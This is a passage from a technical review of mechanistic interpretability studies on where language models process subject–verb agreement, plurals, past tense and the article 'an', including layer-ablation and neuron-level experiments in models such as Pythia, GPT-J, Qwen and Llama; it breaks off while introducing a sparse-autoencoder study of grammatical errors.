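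Because the grids are arranged by layer and head, a high correlation means that two languages depend on heads in the same layers. It doesn't show whether those heads are in one layer or many. The subjects are all pronouns, so the experiment also doesn't test how the model recognises plural nouns. The researchers kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so the results exclude any different processing that may have led to its errors.

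*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested directions instead of heads. It used distributed alignment search, the method that found the number direction in Pythia-1B's main head, to learn a small set of directions that controls agreement in one language. The same directions could also control agreement in other languages. Such results may not extend to every kind of agreement, since Guerner and colleagues failed with French gender.

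### Shared units across kinds of agreement

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked whether models use the same components for subject–verb, determiner–noun and pronoun agreement. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 tasks in BLiMP, the benchmark He and colleagues used.

A "unit" in this study is one entry of the residual stream after one layer. For each task, the researchers read every unit at the last token of each sentence and picked the 1% whose size differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical versions. The selection was fairly stable. Selections made from two halves of the same task shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the task, whereas random selections would share about 1%.

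| Units shared between | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two determiner–noun tasks | 69% |
| Two subject–verb tasks | 40% |
| Two pronoun-agreement tasks | 23% |
| Tasks on different kinds of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| An agreement task and another grammatical task | 6% to 8% |

Different kinds of agreement overlap about two to three times as much with each other as with other grammar. The 69% overlap for determiners is less impressive because some of those tasks are nearly identical. The two tasks that share the most units (86%) differ only in whether the determiner or the noun changes.

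A control test weakens the case for units specific to agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. They point out that this is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, but it is well above the 6% to 8% for other grammatical tasks, so some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word.

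Setting a task's own units to zero lowered accuracy on that task by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. Much of that average came from Gemma and Mistral, which dropped by 20.9 and 12.7 points. The other five models dropped by about 4 points on average, including only 0.8 for DeepSeek's model. Setting the units to an average value instead of zero narrowed the gap, with accuracy falling by 7.9 points for the task's own units and 5.8 for random units.

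*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) criticises the study for not verifying that the units directly affect behaviour. The ablations show that this is too strong as a general objection. But each ablation removed the units for one task and tested that same task. To show that different kinds of agreement depend on shared units, one would have to remove the units that respond to determiner-noun agreement ("these keys") and check whether performance on subject-verb agreement ("the keys are") drops.

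Agreement units in Gemma overlapped by 10% between English and Russian, but by only 2% between English and Chinese, where agreement mostly involves pronouns and the classifier words that link numerals to nouns. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared units for subject–verb number alone across 90 languages. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units.

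The researchers searched the attention and MLP outputs and found most agreement units in the MLPs. The units for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers, while those for pronoun agreement were split between the first and last layers. They found few syntactic units of any kind in the middle layers, where most probing studies report their best results.

This late peak is hard to interpret because the search looked at entries of output vectors. In Arora and colleagues' study of Llama, the same kind of unit produced a peak in the last two layers that largely disappeared when they counted neurons instead. The search also read only the last token of each sentence, often well after the verb, so it could not detect a unit that marks "keys" as plural at "keys" itself.

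## Producing a plural, a past tense or the article “an”

Most of the experiments so far test whether a model matches a verb to a subject that is already in the text. There is less evidence on how a model produces an inflected word such as "keys". Most of that evidence comes from artificial prompts, and some of the most detailed experiments concern the past tense or the article "an" rather than plurals.

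### A single matrix from singular to plural

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) looked for a shortcut from a word to its inflected form. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27, and pairs of related words such as "society" and "societies". Each prompt contained eight example pairs followed by a new noun, so that GPT-J would continue with the noun's plural.

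They recorded the noun's state $s$ at one of layers 3 to 9, and the final state $F(s)$ from which GPT-J predicts the plural. They then calculated the derivative of the final state with respect to the noun's state. This is a matrix, and each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes with one number in the noun's state. They averaged the matrix over eight nouns:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right|_{s_i}$$

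To test $W$, they multiplied it by the state $s$ of a noun outside the eight, applied the unembedding matrix to the result, and checked whether the top token matched GPT-J's own prediction. They call the share of matches faithfulness. They also tested an older version of the method, which rescales $Ws$ by a factor $\beta$ and adds a constant vector $b$, giving $F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$.

| Relations | Model | Matrix alone | With added constant |
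|---|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations | GPT-J | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations, such as facts and word meanings | GPT-J | 40% | 61% |
| Plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese | Llama-7B | 56% | 68% |
| Typical colours of things | Llama-7B | 19% | 70% |

The GPT-J scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever of layers 3 to 9 worked best. Faithfulness also counts only the first token of the answer. For nouns in "-ness", 35 of 48 top predictions contained only the stem, which can still count as a match if GPT-J splits the word at that point. English plurals do not have this problem, as all 42 in the same check came out in full. The matrix also turned "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women". The scores for other languages are harder to interpret because a tokeniser that splits many of their words may give a singular and its plural the same first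 token.

The result shows that GPT-J's mapping from singular to plural is simple, but not which layers perform it. The derivative runs from the noun's layer to the top, so it combines the effects of every layer in between. If a signal of 1 in the noun's state becomes 4 in the final state, one layer might have multiplied it by 4 or two layers might each have doubled it, and the entry in $W$ would be 4 in both cases. The researchers chose to read the noun in layers 3 to 9 because earlier work had found that a word's state in the middle layers strongly affects the prediction, so that range doesn't show where pluralisation happens either.

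Xia and Kalita did not test causality, which one could do by editing the noun's state so that $W$ predicts a different word, then checking whether GPT-J's output changes to match. They expect the output would change, because the study that introduced the method found that faithfulness and causal effect tend to be correlated.

They also found that adding one fixed vector to each noun's state, without the matrix, failed to reproduce morphological relations. This doesn't rule out a plural direction inside the model. A noun's state in layer 7 is not yet in the form the unembedding matrix takes as input, and a single added vector probably cannot both convert it to that form and make it plural.

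### Changing a verb to the past tense

Older experiments give a better idea of where a word changes form. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I". They used a technique called the logit lens, applying the model's unembedding matrix after each of its 24 layers to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there.

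On average, the present form rose in the ranking first, and the past form then overtook it in the upper layers. The MLPs seemed to make the change. To test this, Merullo and colleagues recorded an MLP's output on a single past-tense example. They then gave the model strings of random words that led it to repeat a verb, and replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the recorded vector. The past form rose from about seventh to about third place for regular verbs, and from about sixth to third for irregular ones. It reached first place only 7.8% of the time, so the vector reliably raises the past form's rank but is often too weak to determine the word.

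Inserting the vector at any single layer from 18 upwards gave about the same improvement, and replacing all six MLP outputs worked better, so the change does not seem to depend on one particular layer. Merullo and colleagues suggest that several late MLPs each push the state a little further in the same direction.

Their results for plurals were mostly negative. Given one worked example, GPT-2 Medium correctly answered 52% of questions such as "What is the plural of album?". The singular form rose in the model's predictions across the layers and was then replaced by the plural only some of the time. We therefore cannot assume that the late layers that form the past tense also form plurals, even in the same model.

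### Verb and tense in Qwen

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared English with Chinese to separate the choice of verb from the choice of tense. They used English prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" and word-for-word Chinese translations. English requires "walked", but the Chinese verb stays the same. They tested Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers numbered 0 to 23, on 62 regular verbs.

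Zhang and colleagues found two groups of attention heads near the top of the model. Heads 4 and 5 of layer 19, which they call past-tense heads, promote past-tense words in general, including "was" and "were", whichever verb is in the prompt. Head 3 and two others in layer 21, which they call copy heads, promote the verb from the prompt in its various forms, along with similar words. The researchers removed each group in turn, and separately removed the MLPs in the last four layers.

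| Removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads, layer 19 | Past form hardly moves; present forms rise 83 places | Correct verb rises 5 places |
| Copy heads, layer 21 | Past forms fall 142 places; present forms fall 221 | Verbs fall 202 places |
| MLPs, layers 20 to 23 | Correct top prediction falls from 58% to 18% | Correct top prediction falls from 25% to 24% |

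Without the copy heads, the model no longer predicts the right verb in either language, but its top predictions in English are still mostly past-tense words. Removing the past-tense heads mainly moves present-tense forms up in the model's predictions, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the wrong form more than they promote the right one.

Removing the MLPs had the clearest effect on inflection. The share of English cases in which the model ranked the past form above the present form fell from 97% to 47%, which is about chance. In one example, "visited" dropped by one place while forms such as "visit" and "visits" moved up, so the model still predicted the right verb but no longer reliably in the right form. The Chinese score barely changed, which makes general damage a less likely explanation, although that score had less room to drop because the model started with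 only a quarter of the answers right.

In this model, the components that matter for the past tense are in the last five layers. Information about tense arrives through layer 19 and information about the verb mainly through layer 21, so only the MLPs in layers 21 to 23 receive both. Zhang and colleagues removed all four MLPs together, so their result does not show whether one of them accounts for most of the effect.

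The comparison is also confounded because only the Chinese answer is already in the prompt. Late MLPs might therefore matter for any task the model cannot solve by copying, whatever the language. Merullo and colleagues found such a difference within English. In the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, removing 24 MLPs cut accuracy to 1% when the answer needed a capital letter that the prompt lacked ("brown" to "Brown"). When the model could copy the word unchanged, accuracy fell by only 17%. A fairer test of inflection in Qwen would include English prompts that already contain "walked", so that the model only has to repeat it.

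### Choosing “an” before the noun

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word. A left-to-right model has to make this choice before it writes that word, so it needs some information about what it will write next.

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers numbered 0 to 35, a single neuron near the top strongly affects the choice between "a" and "an". After a prompt that leads the model to expect "an apple", the model gives "an" a probability of 64%. If "lemon" replaces "apple", the model prefers "a". Patching neuron 892 of layer 31 from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt restores 50% of the difference between the scores of "an" and "a". Patching that layer's entire MLP restores 49%, so its other neurons make no net contribution.

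The neuron's output weights point almost directly towards the token "an", so it raises that token's score whenever it is active. The late neurons in Pythia-1B that select between verb forms work in a similar way. The logit lens shows the model moving towards "a" through most of its layers and switching to "an" only at layer 31. Earlier layers probably establish that an article comes next, and "a" is the more common article.

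The patching result comes from one pair of prompts, but the neuron is active in other text too. Across about 10 million tokens, "an" was more often the top prediction when the neuron was more active, and it was always the top prediction at the highest activations. The relation is noisy, and some other neurons also promote "an". GPT-2 Large is also poor at predicting "an", which was its top prediction only about 1,500 times in a text where the word occurs 12,000 times.

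A neuron that promotes "an" still needs a signal that a noun that takes "an" is coming. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced such signals in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to approximate what each MLP computes. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model activates features for "accountant" before it writes the article, and these activate features that promote "an".

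To test whether the noun features matter, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in cases the models had got right, and the probability of "an" fell. In cases the models had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability rose sharply. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". When they held all other features fixed, so that the noun features could only affect the output directly, the effect was much weaker. The models therefore seem to use at least two steps, one for the noun and one for the article.

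Only the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest models always produced "a". The layers that handle the article may therefore differ between models partly because small models hardly use the upcoming noun.

A second task involved grammatical number. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to work out that one dog remains and write "is" before "1". The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters always chose "is" when it was correct. The smaller ones mostly failed, and sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction without using the result to choose the verb. When a model succeeded, features for the number 1 activated features that promote "is". The researchers grouped features by meaning rather than by layer, so their circuits show the order of the steps but not how many layers each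 step spans.

### Plurals on request

More recently, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that explicitly require a plural. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a list such as "dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse:" and applied the logit lens to the output of individual attention heads. Head 22 of layer 13 and head 8 of layer 18, in the middle of the model's 32 layers, produced words like "multiple", "trio" and "dozen", which describe the task without giving the answer. Other heads, which the researchers call retrieval heads, produced the answer itself.

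Neither head is necessarily dedicated to plurals. When the prompt is to give the opposite of "push", the same head in layer 13 produces "opposite" and "reverse". It seems to represent whichever task the prompt specifies. Across 17 tasks, activating such heads in prompts that lacked instructions recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) inserted the request for a plural or past tense directly into a model's internal state. For each task, Nadaf averaged the state at the last token over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. Nadaf then added the result, called a function vector, to the state at the last token of new prompts. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this produced the right plural 85% to 100% of the time and the right past tense 82% to 98% of the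 time. The plural vector also worked on prompts with different wording, with accuracy above 99% in two versions of Gemma.

Across the 12 tasks in the study, the vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens could detect the right answers only in layers 28 to 32. The vectors decode to unrelated words even when they work well, so Nadaf interprets them as instructions that later layers carry out. The model may therefore form the plural in a different layer from the one where a plural vector works best. An experimenter would locate pluralisation in the early layers by only adding vectors, but in the late layers by only using the logit lens.

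The high accuracy Nadaf reports is the best result over all layers and strengths, and every prompt already contained a word that identified the task. The vectors also worked best on tasks the models could partly do without them. The vectors may therefore do more to get the model to answer in the right format than to supply the idea of a plural.

### After “two” and “these”

In ordinary text, a model has to predict a plural such as "keys" from a cue such as "two" or "these" rather than from an explicit request, and little research has examined how it does this. The closest evidence comes from Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who found units for determiner–noun agreement in late layers. However, these units show how a model responds to "these key" after reading the noun, not how it predicts "keys". The units they found for irregular word forms were split between the first and last layers.

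Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, show what the last step could look like. They averaged the difference between plural and singular nouns in the unembedding matrix, which gives a single plural vector $u_{\text{plural}}$. They then replaced the separate entry for each plural with a sum:

$$\text{score(keys)} = h \cdot u_{\text{key}} + h \cdot u_{\text{plural}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's final state. For example, if "key" scores 5, "drawer" scores 4 and the plural vector adds 2, then "keys" scores 7 and "drawers" scores 6. A word like "two" could raise the score of every plural noun at once by increasing $h \cdot u_{\text{plural}}$, while the rest of the sentence determined which noun scored highest.

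Reif and colleagues applied the same idea to other inflections and to capital letters, in both the input and output tables. They could remove up to 10% of the vocabulary with little loss of performance after fine-tuning only the added vectors. Existing models can therefore work with a separate stem and ending. The experiment does not show whether they normally choose plurals this way, or which layer would add the plural component after "two".

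On the input side, the researchers added a plural vector to the embedding of a singular noun, then used another prompt to get Llama 3.1 8B to write out the word the result represented. It wrote the correct plural for 92% of the nouns whose plurals are single tokens. When they first passed the vector through the model's early layers, the figure was 96%, though this counts a noun as correct if the model succeeded at any of ten layers. These results are consistent with those in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), which used attention heads that copy tokens to find a part of Llama-2-7B's state where "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gives "dancing".

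*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion for a model with 124 million parameters. At the embedding, the researchers found fewer than 30% of words' inflected relatives among their ten nearest neighbours, and the first two layers did not improve on this. They conclude that the ability to turn "run" into "ran" must come from deeper layers, from attention patterns or from some interaction they had not isolated. Model size may explain the difference, but the tests also measure different things. "Keys" can differ from "key" in the same direction as "cats" differs from "cat" even if the nearest neighbours of "keys" are words like "locks" and "doors".

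The gap is wider for plurals that the tokeniser splits into a stem and an ending. When Reif and colleagues built single vectors for plurals that Llama stores as several tokens, the model recognised 30% at the embedding and 56% after some early layers. This suggests that early layers do more for rare plurals than for common ones, although the experiment tested reading plurals rather than writing them.

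If a tokeniser makes a plural ending a separate token, as it might with the final "s" of "two axolotls", the model has to produce the stem first and then predict the ending from the stem's last token. After "two axolotl", some attention head has to bring in information from "two", or from a later position that already holds it, before the model can predict the "s". This resembles verb agreement more than the choice of "keys" after "two", so the same model might use different layers for common and rare plurals. One could test this by patching each layer between prompts with "one" and "two", separately for nouns with single-token plurals and nouns whose ending is a separate token.

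## Removing whole layers and measuring the damage to grammar

A cruder way to test which layers matter is to remove whole layers and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Most such experiments average the damage over ordinary text. Only a few measure grammar separately, and the most detailed of those removes much less than a whole layer.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 6 before layer 5. They compared the altered models' predictions with those of the intact models on a million tokens of text.

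Most of these changes did surprisingly little harm. The models typically kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token, and models with more layers lost less. The exceptions were changes to the first and last layers. Without its first layer, a model spread its probability thinly over many tokens, and its predictions became useless. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, though GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so some of the computation there probably doesn't depend on the order of the layers.

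Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections explain this robustness. Each layer only adds to a running total, so removing one layer leaves most of the later layers' input intact, and training can build several parallel paths to the same prediction. GPT-2 may be more robust than Pythia because its developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, or because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

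If other layers can compensate for a missing one, the measured effect of removing it understates its normal contribution. This can happen when a duplicate signal exists elsewhere in the model, or when a later component counteracts the signal, like the neurons near the top of Pythia-1B that weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. If such neurons cancel a quarter of whatever agreement signal reaches them, removing a layer that supplies a signal of 2 reduces the final signal by only 1.5.

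The measured damage also depends on how a layer is removed. Lad and colleagues used zero ablation to keep the deletions comparable with the swaps. Suppose a layer adds (5, 1) to the stream after plural subjects and (5, −1) after singular ones. Mean ablation replaces both with their average, (5, 0), which removes only the information about number. Zero ablation replaces both with (0, 0), which also removes the 5 that later layers received on every input during training, so their predictions may get worse for reasons unrelated to plurals.

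*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore replaced components' outputs with their averages, computed separately for each token position, to test which components a model needs for judging grammaticality. But an average can be a value the component never outputs, such as 0 for a component that outputs 1 half the time and −1 the other half. The choice of replacement value can also change the conclusion. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, using averages removed most of the difference in effect between replacing the outputs of a task's own units and those of random units.

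### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that the ends of the model are fragile because layers at different depths do different kinds of work. In the first stage, which they call detokenization, the earliest layers join tokens that belong to the same word or name. As evidence, they cite the damage from deleting the first layer and the finding that heads in early layers put more of their attention on the previous five tokens than later heads do. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, head 5 of layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece. A plural that the tokeniser has split into stem and ending would need a head like this, but "keys", which is a single token, would not.

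In the second stage, feature engineering, layers up to about the middle of the model build information about the text without turning it into a prediction. Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and found that the intermediate predictions hardly moved towards the final one in these layers. The evidence that these layers build features comes mostly from other researchers' probing and patching. If the scheme is right, we would expect a model to work out that "keys" is the subject of a coming verb in roughly these layers.

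From about halfway through the model, the intermediate predictions approach the final one. Lad and colleagues link this to prediction neurons, whose output weights strongly raise the scores of a few particular tokens. These neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through. They call this third stage prediction ensembling because many neurons seem to contribute to the prediction of the next token, and removing one layer's contributions rarely changes the result.

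Suppression neurons, which strongly lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers. The MLPs there also add their largest vectors to the residual stream. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening, although in some Pythia models the prediction becomes less certain at the very end. They suggest that suppression neurons may sometimes correct overconfidence.

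In one experiment on word endings, Lad and colleagues collected passages in which the next token either was or wasn't "ing", and trained probes on 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL. Probes on several neurons predicted "ing" better than probes on one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This fits the evidence that several late MLPs together form the past tense in GPT-2 Medium. But a probe can combine neurons in ways the model doesn't, and Lad and colleagues did not remove these neurons to see whether "ing" became less likely.

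The four stages come from averages over a million tokens of every kind. Lad and colleagues warn that this averaging may hide effects on particular classes of token, and that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap.

### A profile of 30 layers

*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) measures the importance of individual layers in SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers numbered 0 to 29. The study replaces each layer's weights with the average of the weights in the layers directly below and above. It calls this ablation, but the layer isn't removed. It still writes to the residual stream, and its output may harm the model's performance more than no output would.

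The table shows the percentage change in perplexity. Each layer's number is the sum of its row and column numbers, so layer 11 is in row 10 under +1.

| Layer | +0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 | +8 | +9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2,737 | 186 | 13 | 23 | 8 | 9 | 20 | 2,396 | 378 |
| 10 | 9,871 | 63,419 | 6 | 24 | 5 | 11 | 20 | −0.6 | 17 | 3 |
| 20 | 26 | 24 | 28 | 67 | 115 | 23 | 19 | 135 | 212 | – |

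The study lists a change of zero for layers 0 and 29. Each has only one neighbour, so the method probably left them unchanged. Neither layer is dispensable, since adding random noise to the weights of layer 29 raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289.

Changing layer 11 does the most damage, but perplexity exaggerates its lead over the other layers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so multiplying it by 635, as the change to layer 11 did, means adding about 6.5 to the loss. Changing layer 10 adds 4.6, and changing layer 1 adds 3.3. Layer 11 accounts for 79% of the total change across the 28 layers when measured in perplexity, but only 25% when measured in loss. Both are well above the roughly 4% it would have if the damage were spread evenly.

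The experiment used only ten sentences, which is too few to establish Wietrzykowski's claims that layers 8 to 11 are the model's reasoning core and that layers 14 and 17 are "anti-layers" that make the model worse. It also doesn't provide good evidence of compensation. Setting the weights of all nine layers classed as redundant to zero raised perplexity to 15.5 million, but the nine include layers 0 and 29, for which the averaging method gave no real measurement.

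Even a careful profile of this kind could not show which layers handle plurals. Suppose one token in a hundred is a verb or noun whose ending depends on a certain layer, and removing that layer raises the loss on those tokens by 2. The probability of the correct form then falls to about a seventh of its previous value, which is a serious grammatical fault. But the average loss rises by only 0.02 and perplexity by 2%, less than for almost any layer in the table, so a layer essential for plurals could look redundant. The large values are no more informative, because a model whose perplexity has increased 635-fold will get plurals wrong along with everything else.

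### How damage travels up the stack

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) bypassed each layer and measured the resulting rise in loss on ten benchmarks of coding, mathematics, reading and general knowledge. They tested ten transformers from the Qwen3 and Llama families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and four Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

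In the transformers, the first layer accounted for 62% of the total damage on average. The figure ranged from 32% in Llama 3.2 1B to 94% in Qwen3-1.7B, and was 54% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the Mamba models it averaged 19%. None of the benchmarks tests grammar, so the transformer figures measure how concentrated general damage is. Similarly, in Pythia-1B, ablating the first MLP at the subject hurt predictions of ordinary text about as much as predictions of the verb.

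Part of the reason early layers look so important is that everything above them depends on their output. Abbes and colleagues describe this with an approximation. If layer $\ell$ would have added $f_\ell$ to the stream, then bypassing it changes the final state by roughly

$$\delta h \approx -\left[\prod_{j>\ell}\left(I + J_j\right)\right] f_\ell$$

Here $J_j$ measures how the output of a later layer $j$ responds to a small change in its input, and $I$ represents the residual connection, which passes the change along unaltered. Suppose, for example, that the stream is a single number and every $J_j$ is 0.1. In a 16-layer model, removing a contribution of 1 at the first layer changes the final state by $1.1^{15}$, or about 4.2. Removing the same contribution at the second-to-last layer changes it by only 1.1, because there is only one later layer to amplify the change.

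Later layers can also shrink the damage. If every $J_j$ is −0.1, the early change shrinks to $0.9^{15}$, or about 0.2, of its original size, so Abbes and colleagues do not claim that early layers must always matter more. The approximation also assumes a small change, and deleting the first layer is a very large one.

Abbes and colleagues also ranked layers by how much their weights changed during fine-tuning, and compared this ranking with the one from removing layers. In the eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the layers that changed most tended to be late ones, and the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.39. The correlation was close to zero in the two larger transformers and positive, at 0.24, in the Mamba models. A layer that matters for what a model already does can therefore matter little for what it learns next, or the reverse.

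### Damage to particular structures

Removing a whole layer sometimes damages one ability much more than others. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing layer 23 from a Qwen model sharply increased unmatched parentheses in the code it wrote. Choosing a closing bracket resembles choosing a verb form because both depend on a particular earlier token. The researchers use such results to identify possible failures, but do not assume that the effects of removing single layers add up when several are removed.

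Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, removed layers from six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and compared the effect on different types of sentence. One set of pairs differed only in "and" and "that", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" and "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". Removing a layer did more harm to the version with "that", which places one clause inside another, and this difference appeared mostly in the earlier layers. Other contrasts, such as that between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, showed little difference. These results suggest that earlier layers help process nested clauses, which a model needs to do to find the right subject. The comparison does not test whether the model then chooses "is" or "are".

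### Removing negative activations from Llama

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of grammar by depth in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They changed about 1% of the neurons in each MLP of Llama 3.1 8B and left every attention head intact, a far smaller intervention than removing a layer.

It relies on a detail of how modern MLPs work. The number that goes into a neuron's nonlinear function is called its pre-activation. Instead of the textbook function, which blocks all negative values, Llama uses a smooth one called SiLU, defined as $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which lets some of them through. A pre-activation of −1 becomes −0.27, while −5 becomes −0.03. Two inputs can therefore get different outputs from a neuron even when both pre-activations are negative. Kong and colleagues removed this difference by replacing each pre-activation $a$ with

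$$a' = \max(a, 0)$$

Positive values stay the same, and −1 and −5 both become 0.

The neurons were chosen by recording pre-activations on Wikipedia text and selecting the 1% in each layer whose distribution of values was furthest from a bell curve, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. Such neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. In Pythia-1.4B, for instance, one of them strongly separates "for" from "the". In eight of the ten pairs of tokens it separates most, both values are negative.

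Changing neurons in every layer makes a model worse at predicting text in general, so a drop in grammar scores alone would prove little. Kong and colleagues therefore made the same change to the neurons closest to a bell curve, using enough of them to raise perplexity by the same amount. In Llama, this took about 40% of all MLP neurons. They tested grammar with BLiMP and with TSE, which contains about 350,000 sentence pairs on verb agreement, reflexives such as "themselves", and words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

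| Model and test | Intact (%) | Chosen 1% (%) | Perplexity-matched neurons (%) | Random 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

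In Llama and Mistral, removing the chosen neurons brought TSE accuracy almost down to chance, while removing the perplexity-matched neurons did not lower it. The pattern reversed on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, where Llama's error rose by about 4 percentage points without the chosen neurons and 11 without the matched ones. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the chosen neurons have a grammatical role than a rise in loss would be. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where the effects of removing the two sets differed by less than a point on BLiMP.

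### Early layers and agreement

Those scores come from changing all 32 layers at once. To compare depths, Kong and colleagues divided Llama into eight groups of four layers and changed the chosen neurons in one group at a time. On both tests, changing the early groups raised error most, and changing the later ones raised it much less. On BLiMP, changing the early groups had the largest effect on subject–verb agreement and on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words the reader can fill in ("Ann has one old key and Ben has three"). It had less effect on agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "these keys". On TSE, changing only the first four layers increased error on words like "ever" by 20%.

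They then changed the groups cumulatively, starting from the bottom. Error kept rising as they added groups, especially for subject–verb agreement and ellipsis, and determiner–noun agreement now got clearly worse too. This suggests that the chosen neurons in later layers also contribute, even though changing one later group by itself has little effect. Otherwise, error should have levelled off after the first few layers.

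This early peak may be compatible with Arora and colleagues' results for the same model, even though the important neurons in their study were in layer 12 or above at the noun and mostly near the top where the model predicts the verb. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity changes between singular and plural subjects, whereas Kong and colleagues' early neurons may not carry number at all. If the early neurons help the model tell "for" from "the", later layers could use that distinction to work out which noun is the subject, and disturbing these neurons would spoil agreement several layers further up. One could test this by disturbing the early neurons and then restoring the subject's normal state at around layer 12. If agreement recovered, the early damage must have acted through the subject's own position.

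Kong and colleagues also checked for which tokens Llama's predictions worsened most when they changed all layers together. Compared with the perplexity-matched change, the extra loss was on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, not on nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. This fits the drop in agreement, since auxiliaries include "is", "are", "has" and "have". The result for nouns doesn't suggest that these neurons have a special role in producing plurals like "keys", but it doesn't rule one out, because the breakdown pools singular and plural nouns, and the loss on a noun depends mostly on its meaning.

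The difference between zero and mean ablation matters here too. Setting a neuron's negative outputs to zero removes the distinctions between them, but it also raises the neuron's average output, which could disturb later layers by itself. Kong and colleagues instead reversed the sign of the negative outputs. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer raised Llama's perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, much more than zeroing did, and they conclude that the sign carries essential information. But reversing a value moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, so the greater damage could also come from the larger shift in the average. A cleaner test would replace each negative output with that neuron's average negative output, which would remove the distinctions without changing the neuron's overall average.

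### Damage that spares correct sentences

An ablation specific to grammar should change how a model processes grammatical errors without affecting correct sentences. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) tested for this in six models, using sparse autoencoders at four depths. They looked for features that are more active on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than on the matching grammatical ones, and set them to zero in one layer at a time. If these features detect errors, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable and barely affect grammatical ones.

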